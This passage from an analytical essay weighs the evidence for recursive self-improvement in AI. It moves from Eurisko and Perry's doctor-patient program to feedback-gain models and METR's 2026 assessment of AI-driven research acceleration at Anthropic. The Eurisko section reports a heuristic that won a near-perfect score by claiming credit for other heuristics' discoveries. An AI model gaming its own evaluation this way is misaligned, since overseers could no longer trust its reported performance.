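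Eurisko could also learn from its mistakes in editing itself. One of its rules was that anything that had often worked was worth generalising, so it tried to generalise a successful heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its condition to an "or". The new version's condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the error, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition. After trying them out, it kept two.

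Some of Eurisko's other edits were less successful. It sometimes replaced a slow equality test in its own code with a faster one, which improved the code in a few cases but usually caused bugs. Lenat also let it rewrite the code that controlled the whole program, and those edits always caused bugs. One new heuristic earned a near-perfect score by assigning itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries, so Lenat had to put part of the code off limits. Another was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

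Eurisko's most famous success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament had fleets of about 20 large ships. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes Eurisko had found, but it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

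Lenat gave Eurisko more help with the 1981 fleet than the journalist George Johnson suggested when he wrote that it designed the fleet on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the game, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and said that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

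### The doctor and the patient

Mike Perry tried a simpler kind of recursion for his PhD in 1984. His system worked roughly like this:

1. Start with two identical copies of a program, a "doctor" and a "patient".
2. The doctor changes the patient's rules for solving problems.
3. The patient works on a problem for a fixed time, such as finding a short route through many cities. Its result tells the doctor whether the change helped.
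4. Once the patient has improved, a copy of it replaces the doctor, and the process repeats.

Perry hoped that each doctor would be better at its job than the last, so that intelligence would grow exponentially. The first improved doctor found a few more improvements, but after two or three rounds the doctor couldn't find any.

The program had only a few techniques and could make only limited changes to itself, so it may have found the best version within its reach. Each improvement may also have made the program more complicated and so harder for the next version to improve.

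### Hall's case for and against the "bootstrap fallacy"

Hall asks whether there is a level of ability above which a program could improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run.

Besides the limits of animal learning, he gives two main arguments against it. One is the record of past programs, which could learn from experience only within a predefined area. General programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Research on programs that write programs faded in the 1980s, and the approach that survived, genetic programming, ran into the same limits as AM and Eurisko.

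The other argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations to others. A program that assumes every shape is a straight line can learn a line from two points but can never learn a circle. With a weaker bias it could learn more shapes, but it would need more data and a longer search. So any learner fast enough to be useful seems limited in what it can learn.

Hall argues against such a law, citing a prediction method devised by Ray Solomonoff that weighs every program that could have produced the data. The method would eventually find any regularity in any sequence, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and concludes that no theorem could show that learning must stop at a fixed level. This seems right about learning programs in general, but it doesn't follow that any one program could find the better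 approximations by itself.

He also argues that humans crossed some mental threshold that our closest relatives did not. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, he writes, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He admits that his source for this was already out of date.

Hall thinks the scientific community is the strongest counterexample. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the community keeps learning and sometimes abandons basic assumptions that earlier scientists could hardly question. He also uses the community to answer the argument about bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many until one fits. He reasons that if engineers can build one machine as intelligent as a human, they can build a community of them.

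Science has improved its own methods through statistics, better instruments and computers. Hall can say only that there doesn't *appear* to be an upper bound on what science can learn. Science has also always had new experiments and new people to draw on, so its history shows that a system can improve its own methods for centuries, but not that a program could do so with much less help.

### Kruel's three kinds of possibility

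Alexander Kruel, a blogger, thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have left out most of the argument. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) says they must show that fast recursive self-improvement is possible in three ways:

- **Logically.** Improvement might become so difficult that even the best possible methods would gain very little from more computing. Kruel's verdict on this is "We just don't know."
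- **Physically.** The best theories of intelligence are abstract, and nobody knows how well they apply to real machines.
- **Economically.** Half a gram of antimatter could destroy a city, but by the estimate he cites it would take two billion years to make that much. Self-improvement might likewise be possible but too expensive, since it could require new chip factories and slow experiments.

He adds that the case for an explosion also requires that such a process be the normal result of building a general AI, and that general AI arrive quickly. He considers the case weak because all five claims have to be true.

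However, anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible, so the chance that the first three conditions all hold is just the chance that self-improvement is economically feasible. Kruel's challenge is still fair, because an argument that no law forbids self-improvement does not show that it is economically feasible. But he asks for evidence of a *fast* process, and the lack of such evidence is not evidence that a law forbids slower ones.

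### How much do the failures prove?

The track-record argument depends on how likely the early researchers were to succeed if success was possible. Call this probability q. If self-improving programs are impossible, failure was certain. If they are possible, the chance of failure was 1 − q. The failures therefore multiply the odds that such programs are possible by

1 − q

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such programs are possible. The failures reduce that to about 9% if q was 0.9, but only to about 49% if q was 0.05.

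There are good reasons to think q was low. Eurisko ran for more than 10,000 hours in all, mostly designing computer chips, but on computers of the early 1980s. AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training used about 45,000 chip-hours on vastly faster chips. In 2007 Hall estimated that running a single human-level AI would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. The failures were also not independent, because a lack of computing power held all these programs back. Another small program's failure would therefore be little evidence of what a large one could do.

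Later systems can do some of what AI had failed to do by 2007. Hall called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed areas of AI, and expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models now write much better code than the systems he knew, and recent self-rewriting agents depend on this ability. In another post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero has since done so, as a reader's comment on the post seems to point out.

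These successes show that programs can improve themselves and get better at doing so. No finite experiment could refute Hall's bootstrap fallacy, because it concerns improvement without limit. The record supports the more modest expectation that any particular self-improving program will eventually stall.

### Four comparisons with perpetual motion

Inventors of perpetual motion machines never had a partial success. A wheel that produced even slightly more work than it used would already have broken the law of conservation of energy, and Bessler, whose wheel came closest to seeming to do so, kept its mechanism hidden. By contrast, Eurisko sped up some of its own code and learned from a bad edit, and Perry's program improved for two or three rounds. A law that allowed these first steps but stopped later ones would only limit how far software can improve itself.

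The failed wheels also share a cause that engineers can measure, since none puts out more energy than it takes in. The explanations for stalled programs vary more. AM's definitions grew too long, Haase thought AM could not build on its own concepts, and Perry's doctor ran out of changes to make. Perhaps the best candidate for a common cause is that changes to a program help less often as it becomes more complicated. But Lenat overcame this obstacle, at least for a while, by dividing heuristics into smaller pieces, whereas no redesign of the wheel could have got around the conservation of energy.

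Conservation of energy eventually explained why every perpetual motion wheel failed. For self-improvement, the proposed conserved quantities have been energy and several measures of information. A program can become much more capable without increasing any of them, so none of them measures capability.

A law that ruled out all recursive self-improvement would also rule out things that already happen. Evolution has produced better ways of evolving, and scientists have invented better ways of doing science. The ban on perpetual motion machines has no such counterexamples, because nothing in nature works as one. A critic could say that the law against self-improvement applies only to computers, but would then have to identify what computers lack that evolution and scientists have.

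### In defence of an unknown law

Even so, the unknown-law argument has a serious point. In 1720, 's Gravesande could not have said what was wrong with his argument for perpetual motion, because his experiments had not yet shown him that he was measuring force wrongly. Competent people can make a mistake that nobody around them can identify, so our failure to find a law against self-improvement is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

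The argument is too broad because it applies to every technology that nobody has built yet. In 1850, many people had tried to fly an aeroplane, no one had succeeded, and there was no complete theory of flight. A critic could have said that flying machines seemed possible only because the law against them was still unknown. If one in twenty of the technologies that look possible to experts turned out to violate an undiscovered law, that would be a reason to take 5% off our confidence in each of them, but not to conclude that a law against any particular one is probable, as the argument does about RSI.

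To argue that past failures point to an undiscovered law, a critic needs a reason that applies to self-improvement and not to aeroplanes. Model collapse is one such reason, but it applies only to programs that learn from their own unfiltered output. The record of stalled programs is another, but it is weak evidence because those programs had so little computing power.

Long before anyone could explain why perpetual motion is impossible, the assumption that it is was also supported by the results people derived from it. Stevin used it to work out how weights balance on a slope, and Carnot used it to find a limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Their results held up, which was good evidence for the assumption. Nobody seems to have derived a comparable result about computers by assuming that self-improvement is impossible. If someone did, and experiments confirmed it, the argument for an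 undiscovered law would be much stronger.

### What a real law would have to contain

A law against self-improvement would need at least the following:

- **A measure of capability.** It would have to apply to very different programs and reflect what they can do with limited time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not.
- **A boundary.** The law would have to specify what belongs to the system and count everything that enters it, including data, test results and computing power.
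- **Rates of exchange.** Joule found how much work it takes to warm a pound of water. A law of self-improvement would similarly have to say how much capability a system can gain from a given amount of data, feedback or computing.
- **A prediction that could fail.** It would have to rule out some program that existing laws allow, while still allowing evolution, science and AlphaZero.

In symbols, such a law might take the form

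ΔC ≤ g(C, D, F, T)

where C is the system's present capability, ΔC is the most it can gain, and D, F and T are the data, feedback and computing time it receives. AlphaZero became far better at chess without any new data or feedback from outside, so g can't always be zero when D and F are zero.

The law would then resemble Carnot's theorem more than the ban on perpetual motion, since it would set a limit but allow improvement up to it. It would stop self-improvement altogether only at levels of capability where g fell to zero no matter how much data, feedback and computing time the system received.

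## Do the improvements compound?

A program can improve itself, and even get better at improving itself, without causing anything like an explosion. The evolved agents in *Hyperagents* started with a much better procedure for improving programs, but their lead had nearly disappeared after 200 rounds. Whether improvements compound depends on the **feedback gain**, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces in the next cycle.

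### Adding up the cycles

Suppose a program improves by one unit, and every unit of improvement leads to g more units in the next cycle. (Here g is a single number, unlike the function g in the law sketched above.) The total improvement is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Call this total S. Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so S = 1 + gS. If g is below 1, this gives

S = 1/(1 − g)

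With a gain of 0.2 the total is 1.25 units, and with 0.9 it is 10. At a gain of 1, every cycle adds as much as the one before, and above 1 every cycle adds more, so the total has no limit. The compiler that improved by 20% on its first pass and 3% on its second had a gain of 0.15. If that gain had stayed constant, the compiler would have improved by about 23.5% in all.

A loop that fades can still matter a great deal, since a gain of 0.9 multiplies the original improvement by ten. Near the threshold, small changes in the gain also have large effects. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total improvement.

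Energy can also go around a loop, as when an electric motor turns a generator that powers the motor. If each is 95% efficient, about 90% of the energy survives each trip, so the gain is 0.9. One joule put in at the start produces a total throughput of about ten joules over all the passes, but the loop never holds more than the original joule. Conservation of energy keeps the gain at or below 1 in any such machine. No known law imposes this limit on self-improvement or guarantees a gain above 1. Researchers have to measure the gain, which may change between cycles. It could start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out.

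### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction instead. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while the rest escape or get absorbed. The average number of new fissions each fission causes, written k, is the reaction's feedback gain.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each fission caused about 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the reaction then doubled in intensity every two minutes. At 0.9994, each stray neutron would have set off about 1,700 fissions on average before the chain died out. Yudkowsky argues that an AI project might similarly move from improvements that each lead to 0.9994 further improvements to ones that each lead to 1.0006, with very different results even though the work would look much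 the same.

The comparison with Fermi's first self-sustaining nuclear pile is a good answer to the track-record argument, because the chain reaction had died out in every pile he built before it. It also shows that a self-sustaining process need not create anything from nothing, since the energy was already in the uranium nuclei.

But the comparison doesn't show that self-improving software will reach the threshold. Fermi could predict how much uranium he needed from measurements on smaller piles, but nobody can yet make a comparable prediction about software. Later improvements to a program are also probably harder to find than early ones, whereas the thousandth fission is as easy to cause as the first. Even in a nuclear bomb, k soon falls below 1, because the explosion blows the uranium apart.

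### Why the gain might be low

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that recursive self-improvement is already common and doesn't lead to explosive growth. His main example is science. Discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly linear. He attributes this to bottlenecks, where improving one part of a system causes another to hold it back. For instance, as the scientific community grows, scientists have to spend more of their time keeping up with each other's work.

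Speeding up one part of a research job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for writing code and five for waiting on experiments. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the job to 5.5 hours, and even instantaneous coding would leave the five hours of waiting. Similarly, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering at AI companies has sped up by 1.6 times, but overall AI progress by only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (experiments also need computing power), and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

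Yudkowsky usually replies to arguments like Chollet's that scientists' brains have stayed the same throughout the history of science. That history is therefore evidence about a loop in which researchers get better tools, not one in which the researchers themselves become more capable. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it doesn't establish the gain of the second loop. Bottlenecks can also ease as researchers improve, since a better researcher may need fewer experiments to settle a question.

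Thorstad puts more weight on diminishing returns. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess.

The chess example depends on how one measures skill. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. As Ord notes in his Forethought paper, Elo is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that adds 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Its gain, the ratio of each year's improvement to the previous year's, is therefore 1 in Elo and 1.78 in odds. Nobody knows which kind of scale is right for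 intelligence, but some conclusions hold on both. For example, if a program's rating levels off, its odds level off too.

The finding about chips has a more surprising answer. Ord discusses an equation from economics that allows for ideas getting harder to find:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because each advance makes the next one harder. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows, as Thorstad would expect.

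Now let AI do the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. With a fixed amount of computing C, the amount of labour is C × A, so every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent of A is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas are getting harder to find. The feedback gain in this model is λ/β, because a permanent doubling of labour eventually leaves technology λ/β doublings ahead of where it would have been, and each of those doublings would double the labour again.

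Bloom's figures allow a rough estimate of this ratio for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor density doubled about 21 times at a fairly steady pace. A steady pace requires λ × 4.2 to equal β × 21, so λ/β is about 5. Chip research has therefore become much harder, but not nearly hard enough to make this loop fade if better chips were to supply research labour in proportion to their density.

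Most of the difficulty is in that "if". Historically, people did the research, and better chips also needed new factories, which cost money and took years to build. Software doesn't need factories, but it does need experiments, and if those are the bottleneck, more labour will bring much less progress than the equation implies. Thorstad is right that returns to research diminish, but it doesn't follow that the gain is below 1. That depends on how fast returns diminish compared with how fast the supply of useful research grows.

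### How quickly can the loop turn?

The speed of growth depends on both the feedback gain, which determines how much each cycle adds, and how long a cycle takes. In Fermi's pile, most of the neutrons from a fission appeared at once, but a small fraction emerged seconds later, which lengthened the average generation to about a tenth of a second. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, a generation would have taken about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have doubled about once a second instead of every two minutes, with the same k.

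Ord argues that models of self-improvement have neglected this "generation time", the time it takes to go round the loop once. Most of them treat improvement as continuous. One common model is dA/dt = A², which says that a system with twice the capability improves four times as fast. Starting from A = 2, capability becomes infinite after half a unit of time. But an AI system can't benefit from its successor's abilities before the successor exists. If each cycle takes one unit of time, the same rule adds A² at the end of each cycle, and capability goes

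2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The number of digits in the measure of capability roughly doubles with each cycle, which is far faster than exponential growth. But capability is still finite after any number of cycles, so it doesn't become infinite at any date.

A singularity, in this mathematical sense, needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time. In 1985, Solomonoff described how that might happen. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

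Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions both hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one. Two extreme cases show how little the size of each improvement matters:

- The nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, and each cycle multiplies capability A by 2^A. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. There is no singularity, although capability soon exceeds any number one could write down.
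- The nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to capability. The times now add up to about 101 years, while the improvements add up to infinity. This loop does reach a singularity.

Generation times can't approach zero, because training an AI model and making chips both take time. Ord therefore expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once the generation time can't fall any further, and he thinks singularities are harder to reach than earlier models suggested. He knows of nobody in the field who believes real capabilities would become infinite. Researchers use models with singularities to describe a period of growth that eventually reaches a limit.

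Ord's result rules out a vertical line on the graph, but it allows growth that would look vertical to the people living through it, so it should not reassure anyone who worries about rapid progress. It also doesn't show whether the gain is high enough to start such growth. A constant gain of 1.1 would produce only exponential growth from cycle to cycle, and growth could stay faster than that only if the gain kept rising.

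### Too weak to sustain itself?

Two analyses from September 2026 tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded that present loops are too weak to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is a gain of 1, Naam's estimate implies a present gain between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only about 11% to 25% to the progress people would make without it.

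Naam expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of most technologies, and to become superhuman in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that this will lead to a runaway process, partly because AI does much worse at real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, succeeded 86% of the time on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and it was no longer in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On benchmarks, Naam would have expected the best model then available to manage tasks of about four hours at the same success rate, 16 times as long.

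He grants that the two sets of tasks differ. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a real task may depend on a conversation from last week. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat benchmark results as forecasts of autonomous research.

Naam's data are weaker evidence about the feedback gain, because they measure how long AI can work unaided, and the gain depends on how much faster the work gets done, whether people or AI do it. A researcher who has to correct an AI every 15 minutes may still work several times faster than she would alone, so the next model would arrive sooner.

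### Measuring AI's contribution to research

The best way to measure a speed-up is to compare the same kind of work with and without AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers. In early 2025, using AI made their tasks take 19% longer. METR had run a second study with newer tools by February 2026 (METR, 2026). Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

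METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured, because the programmers and tasks that AI helped most tended to be missing from the experiment. This problem is likely to get worse as the tools improve and fewer people agree to work without them. METR's first study also showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

AI companies have better data on their own research, but their measures are less direct. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must still have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the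 old and no more verbose, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Writing code is also the part of the job that AI does best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

Kirgis and colleagues found much the same division in July 2026. Their AI agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict when judging someone else's attempt at their own question. The outcome still suggests that the bottleneck at that point was research judgement, which more engineering labour doesn't supply.

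In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Naam points out that the same data show Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but no cases of it completing the work autonomously. The index has two serious weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If a company handed a quarter of its research to AI and the work took as long as before, the index would rise to 25% without any feedback gain.

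In the same month, Anthropic reported a more modest finding on speed, with no sustained doubling in the pace of its overall progress. METR reached a different conclusion two months later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's researchers worked with internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and conducted about 15 interviews.

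The central measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

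METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that these could not explain why it lasted.

The earlier part of the acceleration seems to have had other causes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes what appears to be Anthropic's own account. The people responsible said in interviews that they had made the key advances without significant help from AI. A sharp rise in a capability index is therefore not enough to show that there is a feedback loop.

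The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Three unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

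METR listed several reasons its estimate might be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at everything else. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But the estimate could be too low if further automation is already speeding up the work again.

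Outsiders cannot properly check any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason, but readers still have to take the most important part of the argument on trust. METR did reach a less flattering conclusion than its host had, finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

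By early November, Anthropic's position had also changed. In a filing for its planned share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures than METR. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure reported for a previous model a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

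Even so, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity and a doubling of overall progress may be consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Suppose algorithms contribute two units of growth a year and compute contributes one. To double the total from three to six while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before.
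2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps growing. After several months it might be about 10 times the original.

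Cotra says the last figure is very uncertain. It is close to the staff's own estimate, but agreement between a rough model and an informal poll doesn't strongly confirm either.

In the model, it would also be hard to keep accelerating. With the same numbers, quadrupling the original pace would take 11 units from algorithms, 5.5 times as much as at first. That requires about 30 times the original labour (5.5 squared), even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, and the polls, which may be unreliable, suggest that its contribution doubled within months. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

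Others draw a weaker conclusion from the same evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** He thinks METR's findings show that this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** He strengthened his view of this stage only slightly. The findings count against the extreme position that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. They don't test the more moderate position, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute for experiments would cap progress at several times today's pace.
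- **More research effort produces better AI.** This stage looks a little stronger than before, because some of the recent progress seems to have been easier than expected.

The feedback gain is in effect the product of the gains at the three stages, so one weak stage can keep it low. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability brings two doublings of labour, each doubling of labour brings half a doubling of total effort, and each doubling of total effort brings 0.8 of a doubling in capability. The gain is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. If the first figure were 3, the gain would be 1.2. If compute then became the bottleneck and the second figure fell to 0.2, the gain would drop to about 0.5.

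METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, but was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he used to think, but that it "could still go either way".

METR's figures also allow a crude estimate of the gain. Call the old pace one unit of improvement a year. The latest year brought about 1.9 units, and if AI was responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributed about 0.7. If that contribution came entirely from the previous year's one unit of improvement, the gain is about 0.7, which is well above what Naam's estimate implies but still too low for the loop to sustain itself. But if the true acceleration was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the same calculation gives a gain between 0.24 and 1.6. Some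 of AI's contribution must have come from abilities that models had acquired even earlier, which would lower these figures. AI was also already helping a little in the baseline period, which would raise them.

If the pace of progress doubled a second time without faster growth in compute, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding than the first doubling. With steady human effort and a gain of 0.5, progress would speed up to twice its original pace and then stay there, so it would not double again.
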